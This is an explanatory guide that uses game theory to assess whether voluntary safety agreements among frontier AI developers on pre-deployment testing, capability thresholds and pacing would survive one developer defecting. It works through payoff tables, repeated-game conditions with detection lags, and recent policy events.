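# How to judge whether a safety agreement among frontier AI developers will hold when one may defect

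## What a shared safety agreement is and why it can settle in more than one way

A shared safety agreement is an understanding, written or tacit, among developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that each will accept a costly safety measure if the others do. A developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier of capability. An advanced model may cause harm far beyond the company that built it, but each company pays for its own precautions. A developer that complies while a rival does not can lose customers and fall behind. Whether an agreement holds therefore depends largely on what each developer could gain by breaking it and what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives a way to work this out.

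### Three kinds of agreement

Under shared pre-deployment testing, no party releases a model before it has gone through a common set of safety tests. The main burden of complying is delay, since a finished model earns nothing while it waits. A dispute in the United States gives some idea of how much this delay matters to developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on government review of frontier models before release, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with participating companies. PPC Land reported that an earlier draft proposed a 90-day review window and that the signed order cut it to 30 days after industry pushback. The order is an arrangement between companies and a government, not a pact among rivals, but the industry evidently considered the extra 60 days worth opposing.

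A common safety threshold is an agreed level of dangerous capability or risk at which every party must add safeguards or stop. A developer gives up little until its models reach the threshold, when it must either pay for the safeguards or forgo the benefits of going further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, proposes a series of such thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI would measure capability chiefly by perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts text, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model.

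Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. A developer can pace without stopping, but it gives up part of its lead and the revenue the lead would have brought. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes pacing as taking adequate time to align models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming the work. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

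A real document may fit none of these descriptions neatly. On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* summarises it as four layers of control: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee. None of these is a common test that a model must pass, a level of danger at which work must stop, or a limit on speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing labs, audits can reduce risk by raising safety effort, but the accord does not slow the race because each lab can still choose how much research to do and gains as much as before from speeding up.

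### Who the developers are, and who can compel them

Fortune says people sometimes call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "frontier labs" because they are building the most advanced systems. Those three signed the accord, along with Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which is best known for selling chips to companies that train and run AI models. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. All six signatories are American, so the accord leaves out every developer in China.

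As of early December 2026, no authority compels all of these companies to keep a safety promise they make to one another. Some jurisdictions have AI laws, but none of these covers every developer. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that its signatories have since accepted target dates of the end of December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and the end of January 2027 for the first meeting of the board committee. Missing these dates carries no legal penalty. An Axios article, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

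Amodei has since asked Congress for legislation, arguing that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that such rules would impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb and small firms cannot. Existing law may even hinder a private agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination among companies is legally challenging and needs government support. So for now, a shared safety agreement can hold only if its parties find it worth keeping.

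### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game in the mathematical sense consists of players, strategies and payoffs. The players are those whose choices affect the result, in this case the developers. A strategy is a player's plan of action, and in the simplest version each developer has two, to comply or to defect. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome from one player's point of view. It can include revenue, market position, reputation and the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt the player too, but it includes harm to the public only so far as the developer cares about that harm or has to pay for it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can pause or race, and finds that pacing becomes easier to support if the firms count any of society's losses as their own.

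A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. You can check for one by asking whether each player would do better by switching while everyone else's choices stay fixed. A unilateral deviation is when one party breaks an agreement that all the others keep. If any party would gain by doing this, universal compliance is not an equilibrium, and the agreement depends on goodwill or some outside force.

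An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. Two developers can be in equilibrium even though both are racing and both wish neither were, because each would do worse by slowing down alone.

With two developers in the same position, four numbers describe the whole game. R is a developer's payoff when both comply, T its payoff when it alone defects, P its payoff when both defect, and S its payoff when it alone complies. The letters traditionally stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff. Developer A's payoff comes first in each cell:

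| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | R, R | S, T |
| **A defects** | T, S | P, P |

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, A and B, each developer's possible payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S. If B complies, A gets R by complying and T by defecting. If B defects, A gets S by complying and P by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning. Joint defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both developers would prefer to comply together and get R instead of P.

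The stag hunt comes from a passage by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone, and the others then go hungry. In this game, the payoff when both developers comply (R) is larger than the payoff for defecting while the rival complies (T), so a developer that expects its rival to comply does best by complying. The payoff when both defect (P) is still larger than the payoff for complying while the rival defects (S), so a developer that expects its rival to defect does best by defecting.

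| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice if the other complies | Defect (T > R) | Comply (R > T) |
| Best choice if the other defects | Defect (P > S) | Defect (P > S) |
| Equilibria in pure strategies | Both defect | Both comply; both defect |

"Pure strategies" means that each player makes a definite choice. The stag hunt also has a third equilibrium, in which each player randomises between complying and defecting, but it is unstable. If either side becomes slightly more likely to comply, the other's best choice is to comply outright, and a slight shift towards defection makes defecting the best choice.

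The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether T or R is larger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. This shows that P is larger than S, which is true of both games. It doesn't show whether a developer would keep racing if it were sure that its rivals had slowed, which depends on whether T or R is larger. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, better information about rivals will not help and somebody has to change the payoffs, whereas in a stag hunt, strong assurance that rivals will slow could be enough.

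### Which game the developers are in

Writers on AI races disagree about this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) is not in a party's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, provokes opponents to race as well, and may win a smaller prize than enthusiasts suppose. The paper rejects the case for racing, which it reconstructs as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In terms of the four payoffs, its arguments are reasons to think that T is lower than it looks.

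*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models whether two AI racers pause or race. The outcome depends on four quantities: the capability gap between the racers, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Different values produce four games. In one, both sides pause; in another, both race; and in a third, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The fourth is close to a stag hunt, since both sides would like to pause but each fears that the other will exploit it.

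A small calculation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes the dependence exact. Each of two developers is either always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe one loses everything with probability p. On the experiment's scale R is 59 and S is 5.4 whatever p may be, while T is 121.6 × (1 − p) and P is 68 × (1 − p). Three values of p give three different results:

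| p | R | T | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 0.70 | 59 | 36.5 | 20.4 | 5.4 | Both safe; both unsafe |
| 0.95 | 59 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Both safe |

The first change comes at p ≈ 0.515, where T falls below R, and the second at p ≈ 0.921, where P falls below S. When p is under about 0.13, P is larger than R, so both developers prefer joint recklessness and there is no dilemma. The designers chose these payoffs for an experiment, so 0.515 is not an estimate of any real danger. The wide middle range does carry over to real cases, and at each level of risk within it, safety and recklessness are both equilibria.

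The calculation also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. A careful developer is then exposed to its rival's risks as well as its own, so its caution protects it less. In that model, most of the added risk from racing comes from competition for a commercial prize. If the modellers remove that competition first, the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordination shrinks by over ninety percent.

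The game can also change as the technology advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) compares the two firms' capabilities with a safety benchmark, such as the state of alignment research, that rises at a steady rate. Equally capable firms both pause while they are not too far above the benchmark, and both race once they are well above it. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but in the version with a linear hazard, the racing equilibrium survives even when safety progress is almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

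### Why an equilibrium is not yet a forecast

If an assessor calculates the payoffs of a proposed agreement and finds a stag hunt, universal compliance and universal defection are both Nash equilibria. The assessor cannot tell from this alone which will occur or, if the developers start by complying, whether compliance will last. That compliance is an equilibrium means only that a developer has no reason to defect if it is sure its rivals will comply.

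Developers are seldom sure that their rivals will comply. OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards. A developer in that position must weigh the gain from joint compliance, R, against the chance of complying alone and getting S. Two developers may both prefer joint compliance and still defect because each doubts the other. Game theorists call the equilibrium that is the better choice under this kind of doubt "risk-dominant", and it can leave everyone worse off than the alternative.

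An assessment therefore takes several steps in a set order. The assessor first writes the proposed agreement as a game, with named players, definite choices and a payoff for each result. The assessor then tests for unilateral deviation. If one developer gains by breaking the agreement while the rest comply, the terms fail as they stand. If the agreement passes, the assessor compares compliance with defection when developers doubt one another, then repeats the comparison for many developers of unequal size and strength. Next, the assessor removes one party to see whether the others would still want to comply. Because these tests depend on estimated payoffs and assumptions about how people choose, the assessor has to check the result against experiments and the industry's record on its earlier promises. If the agreement looks weak, the assessor finally revises its terms and runs the tests again.

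## Writing a proposed agreement as a game

An assessor has to estimate the developers' payoffs under a proposal to test every model before release, because the proposal doesn't state them. An error in those estimates can lead the assessor to model a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt.

### What counts as complying

Parties to an agreement on shared pre-deployment testing have to settle which models it covers, which tests apply, who runs them and what result blocks a release. If it covers only public releases, a developer could use an untested model for its own research without breaking the agreement. The agreement would then restrain developers very little if much of the competitive advantage comes from internal use.

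For each way of breaking the agreement, the assessor should also ask who would notice. Rivals see a public release the same day, but they can't tell whether the developer ran the full set of tests, or what it did about a bad result, unless an outside tester has access and permission to report. Internal use is even harder to observe. Detection matters because each developer's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that in every game it analyses, a country wants to speed up if it believes its rival will.

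Compliance can also be a matter of degree. Under a pacing agreement, it depends on how fast a developer moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed at every date, from a full pause to the maximum. Two choices are accurate enough for a testing agreement: a developer either runs the agreed tests and abides by the results, or it doesn't.

### What a defector gains and risks

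A developer that skips the tests and releases while its rival is still testing can sell for weeks without competition from that rival. It may keep some of the customers it wins and more easily recruit researchers who want to work on the leading model. These gains can be smaller than they look. Abraham and colleagues point out that a laggard may benefit from the first mover's work, and that hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that reduces the lead.

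A developer that defects also risks causing a disaster, which would hurt its careful rival too. Liability and regulation can affect the defector alone. A court may hold it responsible for harm, or a regulator may review its next release more closely.

In this section's running example, two developers in the same position, A and B, consider shared pre-deployment testing. The numbers are illustrative and measure value to the developer in arbitrary units. If both test, each gets 10. If only one skips the tests, it takes business worth 6 from the other. Skipping also creates a danger with an expected loss of 4 for each developer, whether one or both skip. A lone defector loses another 4 through liability and regulatory trouble. The example assumes that this last loss disappears when both skip, because it is harder to single out a company for omitting a test that nobody else runs.

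| Result for one developer | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both test (R) | 10 | 10 |
| It alone skips (T) | 10 + 6 − 4 − 4 | 8 |
| Both skip (P) | 10 − 4 | 6 |
| It alone tests (S) | 10 − 6 − 4 | 0 |

R is larger than T and P is larger than S, so this is a stag hunt. If the lone defector faces no liability or regulatory trouble, T rises to 12 while R, P and S stay the same, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

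The expected loss of 4 from the shared danger is an estimate. If a disaster would mean a loss of 80 for the developer, and skipping the tests adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a disaster, the expected loss is 0.05 × 80 = 4. In the variant without liability, a developer that puts the added risk at 10 points has an expected loss of 8, so T falls from 12 to 8, P falls to 2 and S to −4. This developer is in a stag hunt, although its business prospects are the same as before. The game becomes a stag hunt when the added risk exceeds 7.5 points, because the expected loss is then greater than the 6 that a defector would take from its rival. Each developer therefore needs its own ranking of R, T, P and S, based on its own estimates.

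### How the chance of disaster decides the game

An August 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives this dependence for a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each side either builds or refrains. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled system costs W. With probability q the winner loses control, which costs each side D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The four payoffs are then:

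- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

In P, the even chances of winning and losing W cancel out and only the disaster remains. P is larger than S as long as q is below 1, so each side builds if it expects the other to build. Whether joint restraint is an equilibrium depends on T, which must be no larger than 0:

(1 − q)W ≤ qD, or q ≥ W / (W + D)

With W = 10 and D = 90, both illustrative, the condition gives a threshold of 10%:

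| q | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Boundary |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. According to the post, nine is a fairly conservative figure, since disaster here means the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. The post reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the probability is "not zero".

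The harm from losing the race does not appear in the condition, because a side that builds alone cannot lose and there is no race when both refrain. A greater fear of losing lowers S, so restraint requires more trust, but it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

One reader of the post disputed this ratio, arguing that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A chief executive who thinks this way has a much larger W, and might have to believe q is very high before preferring restraint to building alone.

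For companies, the payoff of 0 for joint restraint also needs adjusting, because developers that hold back together still sell the models they have. If joint restraint is worth r to each of them, the threshold falls to (W − r)/(W + D), so with r = 4 in the numerical example it is 6% instead of 10%. An agreement that leaves some danger in place raises the threshold, because a developer that complies still bears the remaining risk. For a testing agreement, the relevant figure is how much skipping the tests raises the probability of AI takeover, which a chief executive's overall estimate of that probability does not provide.

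### Testing the assumptions

The post assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the safety of the winner's system matters. The author conceded in a reply to a reader that joint restraint would become the only equilibrium at high values of q if a loser's uncontrolled system could also cause disaster.

The prize may also be smaller than the post assumes. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that coming first brings domination, since rivals may be only slightly behind and could catch up by stealing a model or training on its outputs. The paper starts from payoffs it attributes to advocates of racing, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and warns that only their order means much. Its arguments about the dangers of a race lower P to 1, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Its doubts about domination then lower T to 3, equal to R, so racing is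 no longer the better choice if the other side complies. A common defense of agreements, that an all-out race would end badly, is an argument about P and cannot make compliance an equilibrium unless the same danger also lowers T.

Assuming that both developers estimate the risk equally is a strong assumption, because one sceptic is enough to destroy the equilibrium in which both refrain. Suppose D is still nine times W, but A puts q at 5% while B puts it at 20%. A builds regardless of what B does. B would prefer that both refrained, but if it knows A's estimate, it expects A to build and so builds too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, accordingly gives each state its own threshold of risk, above which pausing is its best response.

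The third assumption is that each side moves once, whereas real developers choose again with every new AI model. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries can earn returns from ordinary AI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if it brings better interim returns than speeding up alone, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, which makes those returns count for more. A single-move calculation suits a breach that rivals could never respond to. For routine releases, it may overstate the temptation to defect because it leaves out whatever the defector loses in later rounds.

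### The case for a prisoner's dilemma or a rush to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models how competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it is indifferent) to 1 (it finds that as bad as a disaster).

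If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams cause a disaster 50% of the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

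This model includes no agreement, so it gives no value for R or T. It bears on P because it describes what happens when everyone races. Its result about information concerns teams learning how capable their rivals are, whereas parties to an agreement need to know whether their rivals are complying. The result therefore does not mean that monitoring an agreement is dangerous, though a monitoring scheme that reveals capability as well as compliance could do both good and harm.

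More recent advocates of racing argue that restraint cannot last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence looks extremely unstable, because breaking out is too easy and the advantage too great. Hunter Ash argues that a country can hold nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. In his view, a country that refrains cannot respond to one that builds in secret, so deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". That figure follows from the formula only if W is at least as large as D. The rest of Ash's argument is about how terrible it is to comply alone, which concerns S and is also true in a stag hunt.

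Despite its title, the report by Abraham and colleagues reaches a conditional answer. AGI is certain to arrive, and each of two countries develops it at a baseline or an accelerated pace. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

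(0.5 − x) × (value of being first − value of being second) > c

and has two equilibria when c is larger. If x is 0.3 and being first is worth 60 more than being second, the left side is 12, so an expected shared cost above 12 is enough to make joint restraint stable. (These numbers are illustrative.) This is closer to a testing agreement than the August post's model, because nobody gives up the technology and a defector only improves its odds.

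In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using its advocates' own premises. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, they say, a race increases the risks of great-power conflict and of losing control of the technology. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is preferable.

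Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers the most pessimistic model. One player deploys AGI first at a cost I and wins a prize V if there is no disaster, while the other follows and gets nothing. A disaster happens with probability q, and both players then lose D. The leader expects (1 − q)V − qD − I and the follower expects −qD. Because qD appears in both, it doesn't affect the comparison, and leading beats following whenever V exceeds I/(1 − q). But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V exceeds (I + qD)/(1 − q). Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

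With illustrative values of q = 20%, D = 90 and I = 4, the region runs from 5 to 27.5. Doubling D to 180 stretches it from 5 to 50. A worse disaster therefore deters nobody and widens the range of prizes for which players act against their own interest. If each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, going first also seems to reduce the danger, which raises the perceived payoff from going first by D times the difference between the two estimated probabilities of disaster. The players who most fear disaster, if they also distrust their rivals, then have the strongest reason to hurry. Liability that falls only on the player that deploys can still deter because, unlike D, it does not cancel out.

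Tan and the August post disagree less than they seem to. In the post's payoffs, too, the disaster drops out when the rival is going to build anyway, since P − S is (1 − q)W whatever the size of D. The post's threshold comes from comparing building alone with nobody building, and Tan's game leaves out the outcome in which nobody builds. Tan acknowledges this, and says that Abraham and colleagues model the time before a race, while he treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. So his result does not rule out joint restraint as an equilibrium, but it shows that the size of a shared disaster will not deter a developer that no longer believes its rivals can be restrained. An assessor therefore has to look beyond the payoffs to judge whether each developer still thinks its rivals' restraint is possible.

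### Why a common threshold is a different game

Until the parties agree on a level for a common safety threshold, each developer chooses its own level rather than choosing whether to comply or defect. The next table extends the running example to three levels and shows one developer's illustrative payoff for each combination of its own level and its rival's.

| | Rival strict | Rival medium | Rival lax |
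|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Medium** | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| **Lax** | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The four corners are the R, T, P and S of the testing game. In every column the developer does best by matching its rival. Choosing a stricter level than the rival loses business, and most of the danger remains because the rival is laxer. Choosing a laxer level adds danger that outweighs the extra business. All three matching pairs are therefore equilibria, and a finer scale could have dozens. A testing agreement can fail because nobody tests, but a threshold agreement can also hold at a level too lax to do much good.

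Developers may also want different thresholds. A developer that is strong in a particular capability has reason to prefer a measure that gives that capability little weight. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of safety scenarios written as games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It places standard-setting among coordination games, including the "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. An assessor can start from these classifications, but they are the designers' own and aren't evidence about any particular agreement.

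### Errors in the estimates

An assessor worried about catastrophe can easily enter society's losses where the developer's belong. In the running example without liability, T is 12. Suppose a disaster would cost society 2,000 and the developer 80. If skipping the tests adds 5 percentage points of risk, society's expected loss is 100, and using that figure gives T = 10 + 6 − 100 = −84, which wrongly suggests that the developer would run the tests. The developer's own expected loss is only 4, so its T is still 12 and it skips them. In Tan's model, each player counts its own loss in full, but deployment can still have a positive expected value for the leader when it is too early for society, because the two players together lose 2D. Bankruptcy can also limit a company's loss. Its leaders may care about much more than the company's value, but the assessor needs evidence of that, such as costly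 precautions they have already taken.

The other common error is to treat a disputed risk estimate as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, and list differing perceptions as future work. Public statements are poor evidence of what developers believe about the risk, because a developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to stress the danger, and one that is raising money has a reason to play it down.

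The agreement can also fail when both developers estimate the risk equally but don't know that they do. Suppose A and B, again without liability, both put the added risk at 10 percentage points. Each is in a stag hunt and would test if it expected the other to test. But A believes that B's estimate is only 5 points, which would put B in a prisoner's dilemma. A therefore expects B to skip the tests and skips them too, since its payoff would then be 2 for skipping and −4 for testing. If B has the same mistaken belief about A, both skip, though each would have kept the agreement had it known the other's estimate. The assessor should therefore recalculate the payoffs across the range of estimates each developer might plausibly hold, and across the range it might attribute to its rival.

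## Checking whether one developer gains by breaking the agreement

With the payoffs estimated, the assessor can test for unilateral deviation, one developer at a time.

### The single-move test

If each developer chooses only once, the test is the deviation margin, R − T, which is the amount a developer loses by deviating alone. In the running example R is 10 and T is 8, so a lone defector loses 2 and the agreement passes. A negative margin means the developer gains by deviating. At zero, the developer is indifferent, and the agreement holds only through habit or goodwill.

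The assessor can also use the margin to see how wrong the estimates can be before the answer changes. Here, underestimating T by more than 2 reverses the result. T combines four estimates (10 + 6 − 4 − 4), and small errors in them can add up. If the defector would actually take business worth 7, lose 3 from the shared danger and lose 3 through liability, each of these three estimates was off by only one unit, but T becomes 10 + 7 − 3 − 3 = 11 and the margin becomes −1.

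The liability figure is probably the least reliable, because it depends on somebody catching the defector. An expected loss of 4 could come from a 50% chance of a penalty of 8 (again, illustrative numbers). If the chance of paying falls below 25%, the expected loss drops below 2 and the developer gains by skipping the tests.

Developers can also break an agreement partially. In the earlier example with strict, medium and lax safety thresholds, each developer gets 10 if both are strict. A developer that moves alone gets 9 at the medium level and 8 at the lax level. The margin is the difference between 10 and the best alternative, 9, so it is 1. An assessor who checked only the most flagrant breach, the move to lax, would wrongly put it at 2. If both developers are lax, the margin is 3, so the lax outcome is harder to disturb than the strict one, even though both developers prefer the strict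 one.

### When developers deal with each other repeatedly

Without liability, T is 12, the margin is −2 and the agreement fails the single-move test. The prospect of losses in later rounds may still deter a breach. Suppose the developers face the payoffs R = 10, T = 12, P = 6 and S = 0 every quarter, and each follows a "grim trigger" strategy, complying until it detects a breach and then defecting for good.

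The result depends on patience and on the detection lag. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff a quarter from now. The detection lag, L, is the number of quarters before the others can respond. A developer that breaks the agreement gets T for L quarters and P in every quarter after that. It has no reason to resume testing in the meantime, since the others will defect for good once they find out. The two courses are worth:

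- complying: R / (1 − δ)
- breaking the agreement: [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what the defector gains each quarter before the others respond, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when they do. In the example the right side is 2/6, or one third. With a discount factor of 0.8 a quarter:

| Detection lag in quarters | δ^L | Value of breaking | Value of complying |
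|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 44.6 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

Compliance holds for a lag of up to four quarters and fails at five.

This is a standard condition in the theory of repeated games. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) restates it for immediate detection and shows that, with slower detection, the condition uses the discount factor raised to the power of the expected detection time. Economists first worked out much of this for companies that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers two firms that share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit until its rival reacts, and the price war that follows leaves both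 with no profit. The report's threshold is one half, which the formula also gives with R = ½, T = 1 and P = 0.

A discount factor of 0.8 a quarter is much lower than interest rates alone would justify, since an interest rate of 2% a quarter gives about 0.98. But a developer also discounts the future because its dealings with its rivals might end, for example if it goes bankrupt or someone builds a system so powerful that later competition no longer matters. An 18% chance of this each quarter lowers the discount factor from 0.98 to about 0.80. The agreement in the example can hold with a lag of ten quarters if the discount factor is 0.9, but only one quarter if it is 0.5. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint is therefore harder to sustain when a decisive breakthrough may come soon.

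Growth makes an agreement easier to sustain because later quarters count for more. If all the payoffs grow by 10% a quarter, the effective discount factor rises to 0.88 and the tolerable lag doubles to eight quarters. But Ivaldi and colleagues warn that growing markets may attract new firms. If new competitors will erode profits anyway, a firm has less to lose from its rivals' retaliation.

They also find that cheating is most tempting when demand is temporarily high, because the immediate gain is unusually large while the punishment is no larger than usual. A developer that had just trained an exceptionally good model would be in a similar position. With a lag of four quarters, complying is worth only 2.3 more than breaking the agreement, so a model that would bring in an extra 3 in the first quarter if released untested would make breaking it the better choice. The assessor should therefore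 test the agreement under the conditions that make cheating most tempting, because an agreement that holds under average conditions can still fail under those.

### Uncertain detection and false alarms

Nobody knows in advance how long a breach will stay secret. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that players can sustain cooperation even if news of each other's actions arrives after a random delay and, in one model, even if some of it never arrives.

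In the running example, the assessor can replace δ^L with its average over the possible lags. Suppose a breach is equally likely to be detected after one quarter or after nine. The average lag is five quarters, and a certain lag of that length would be too long for the agreement to hold. But the average of 0.8 and 0.134 is 0.467, well above one third, so the agreement holds. Early punishment hurts the defector so much more than late punishment that a good chance of being caught quickly makes up for an equal chance of a long delay. The possibility that a breach is never detected is more damaging. If the lag is otherwise four quarters, the agreement fails once the probability of never detecting the breach exceeds about 19%.

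Rivals don't have to observe a breach directly if they can infer it. In a stable market, as Ivaldi and colleagues note, a firm can tell from its own sales that somebody has undercut it. An AI developer can learn much less from its sales about whether a rival ran its safety tests.

Monitoring can also accuse a developer that has complied. Capitaine and colleagues study players who look for statistical evidence of cheating and stop cooperating permanently once they find enough. If γ is the probability that this ever happens although everyone has complied, a sufficient condition for cooperation is

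δ^L ≥ [T − (1 − γ)R] / (T − P)

with payoffs measured from the worst possible outcome, which is 0 in the example. L is now the expected detection time. A 5% chance of a false alarm raises the right side from 0.333 to 0.417. A lag of four quarters gives 0.410 and narrowly misses, while three quarters still passes. Missing a sufficient condition doesn't prove that the agreement fails, but it does show how little slack there is. A more sensitive monitoring system may detect breaches sooner and still weaken the agreement if it produces many false alarms.

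### When the threat to retaliate is not credible

Retaliation deters only if the defector expects it to happen. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions: the defector must lose enough from the punishment, and carrying it out must be in the punishing firms' own interest. The example meets the second condition because, if A expects B to skip the tests permanently, A gets 6 a quarter by skipping them too and 0 by continuing to test.

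The threat stops being credible when S is larger than P. In the example, the shared danger reduces each developer's payoff by 4 whether one or both skip the tests. Suppose a second careless developer added an expected loss of 7 to each. P would then be 10 − 4 − 7 = −1, so a developer facing a defector would rather keep testing and get S, which is 0. The defector can predict this, so it has no reason to fear that its rival will abandon the tests. The other parties then need a punishment that doesn't add to the danger, such as a financial penalty or the withdrawal of some benefit.

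Even when P is larger than S, both sides would gain by ending the punishment, because each gets 6 a quarter after a breach and could get 10 if they went back to testing. A developer that expects its rivals to end the punishment quickly has little to lose by breaking the agreement. But the punishment doesn't have to last forever to deter a breach. If the lag is one quarter, the defector gains 2 and then loses 4 in a single quarter of joint defection. That loss is worth 3.2 at the time of the breach, which is more than the gain. If the lag is four quarters, the punishment has to last six. A developer may find six quarters of punishment easier to believe in than a permanent breakdown.

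Threats also fail if developers know which release will be the last one that matters. Nobody can punish a breach after that release, so both defect. They then have no cooperation left to protect in the round before, so both defect there too. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, traces this argument back to the first period. The argument requires that everyone can foresee a definite end and that defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. An uncertain end only lowers the discount factor. The second condition fails in the original example with liability, because T is only 8 and both developers can still test in the last round.

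A defector may also gain a lead that its rivals can't reverse by retaliating. Ivaldi and colleagues make this point about innovative industries, where a breakthrough can protect one firm from much of its rivals' retaliation. If the defector in the example earned 9 a quarter instead of 6 after the others responded, the threshold would rise from one third to two thirds. The agreement would then fail at a lag of two quarters.

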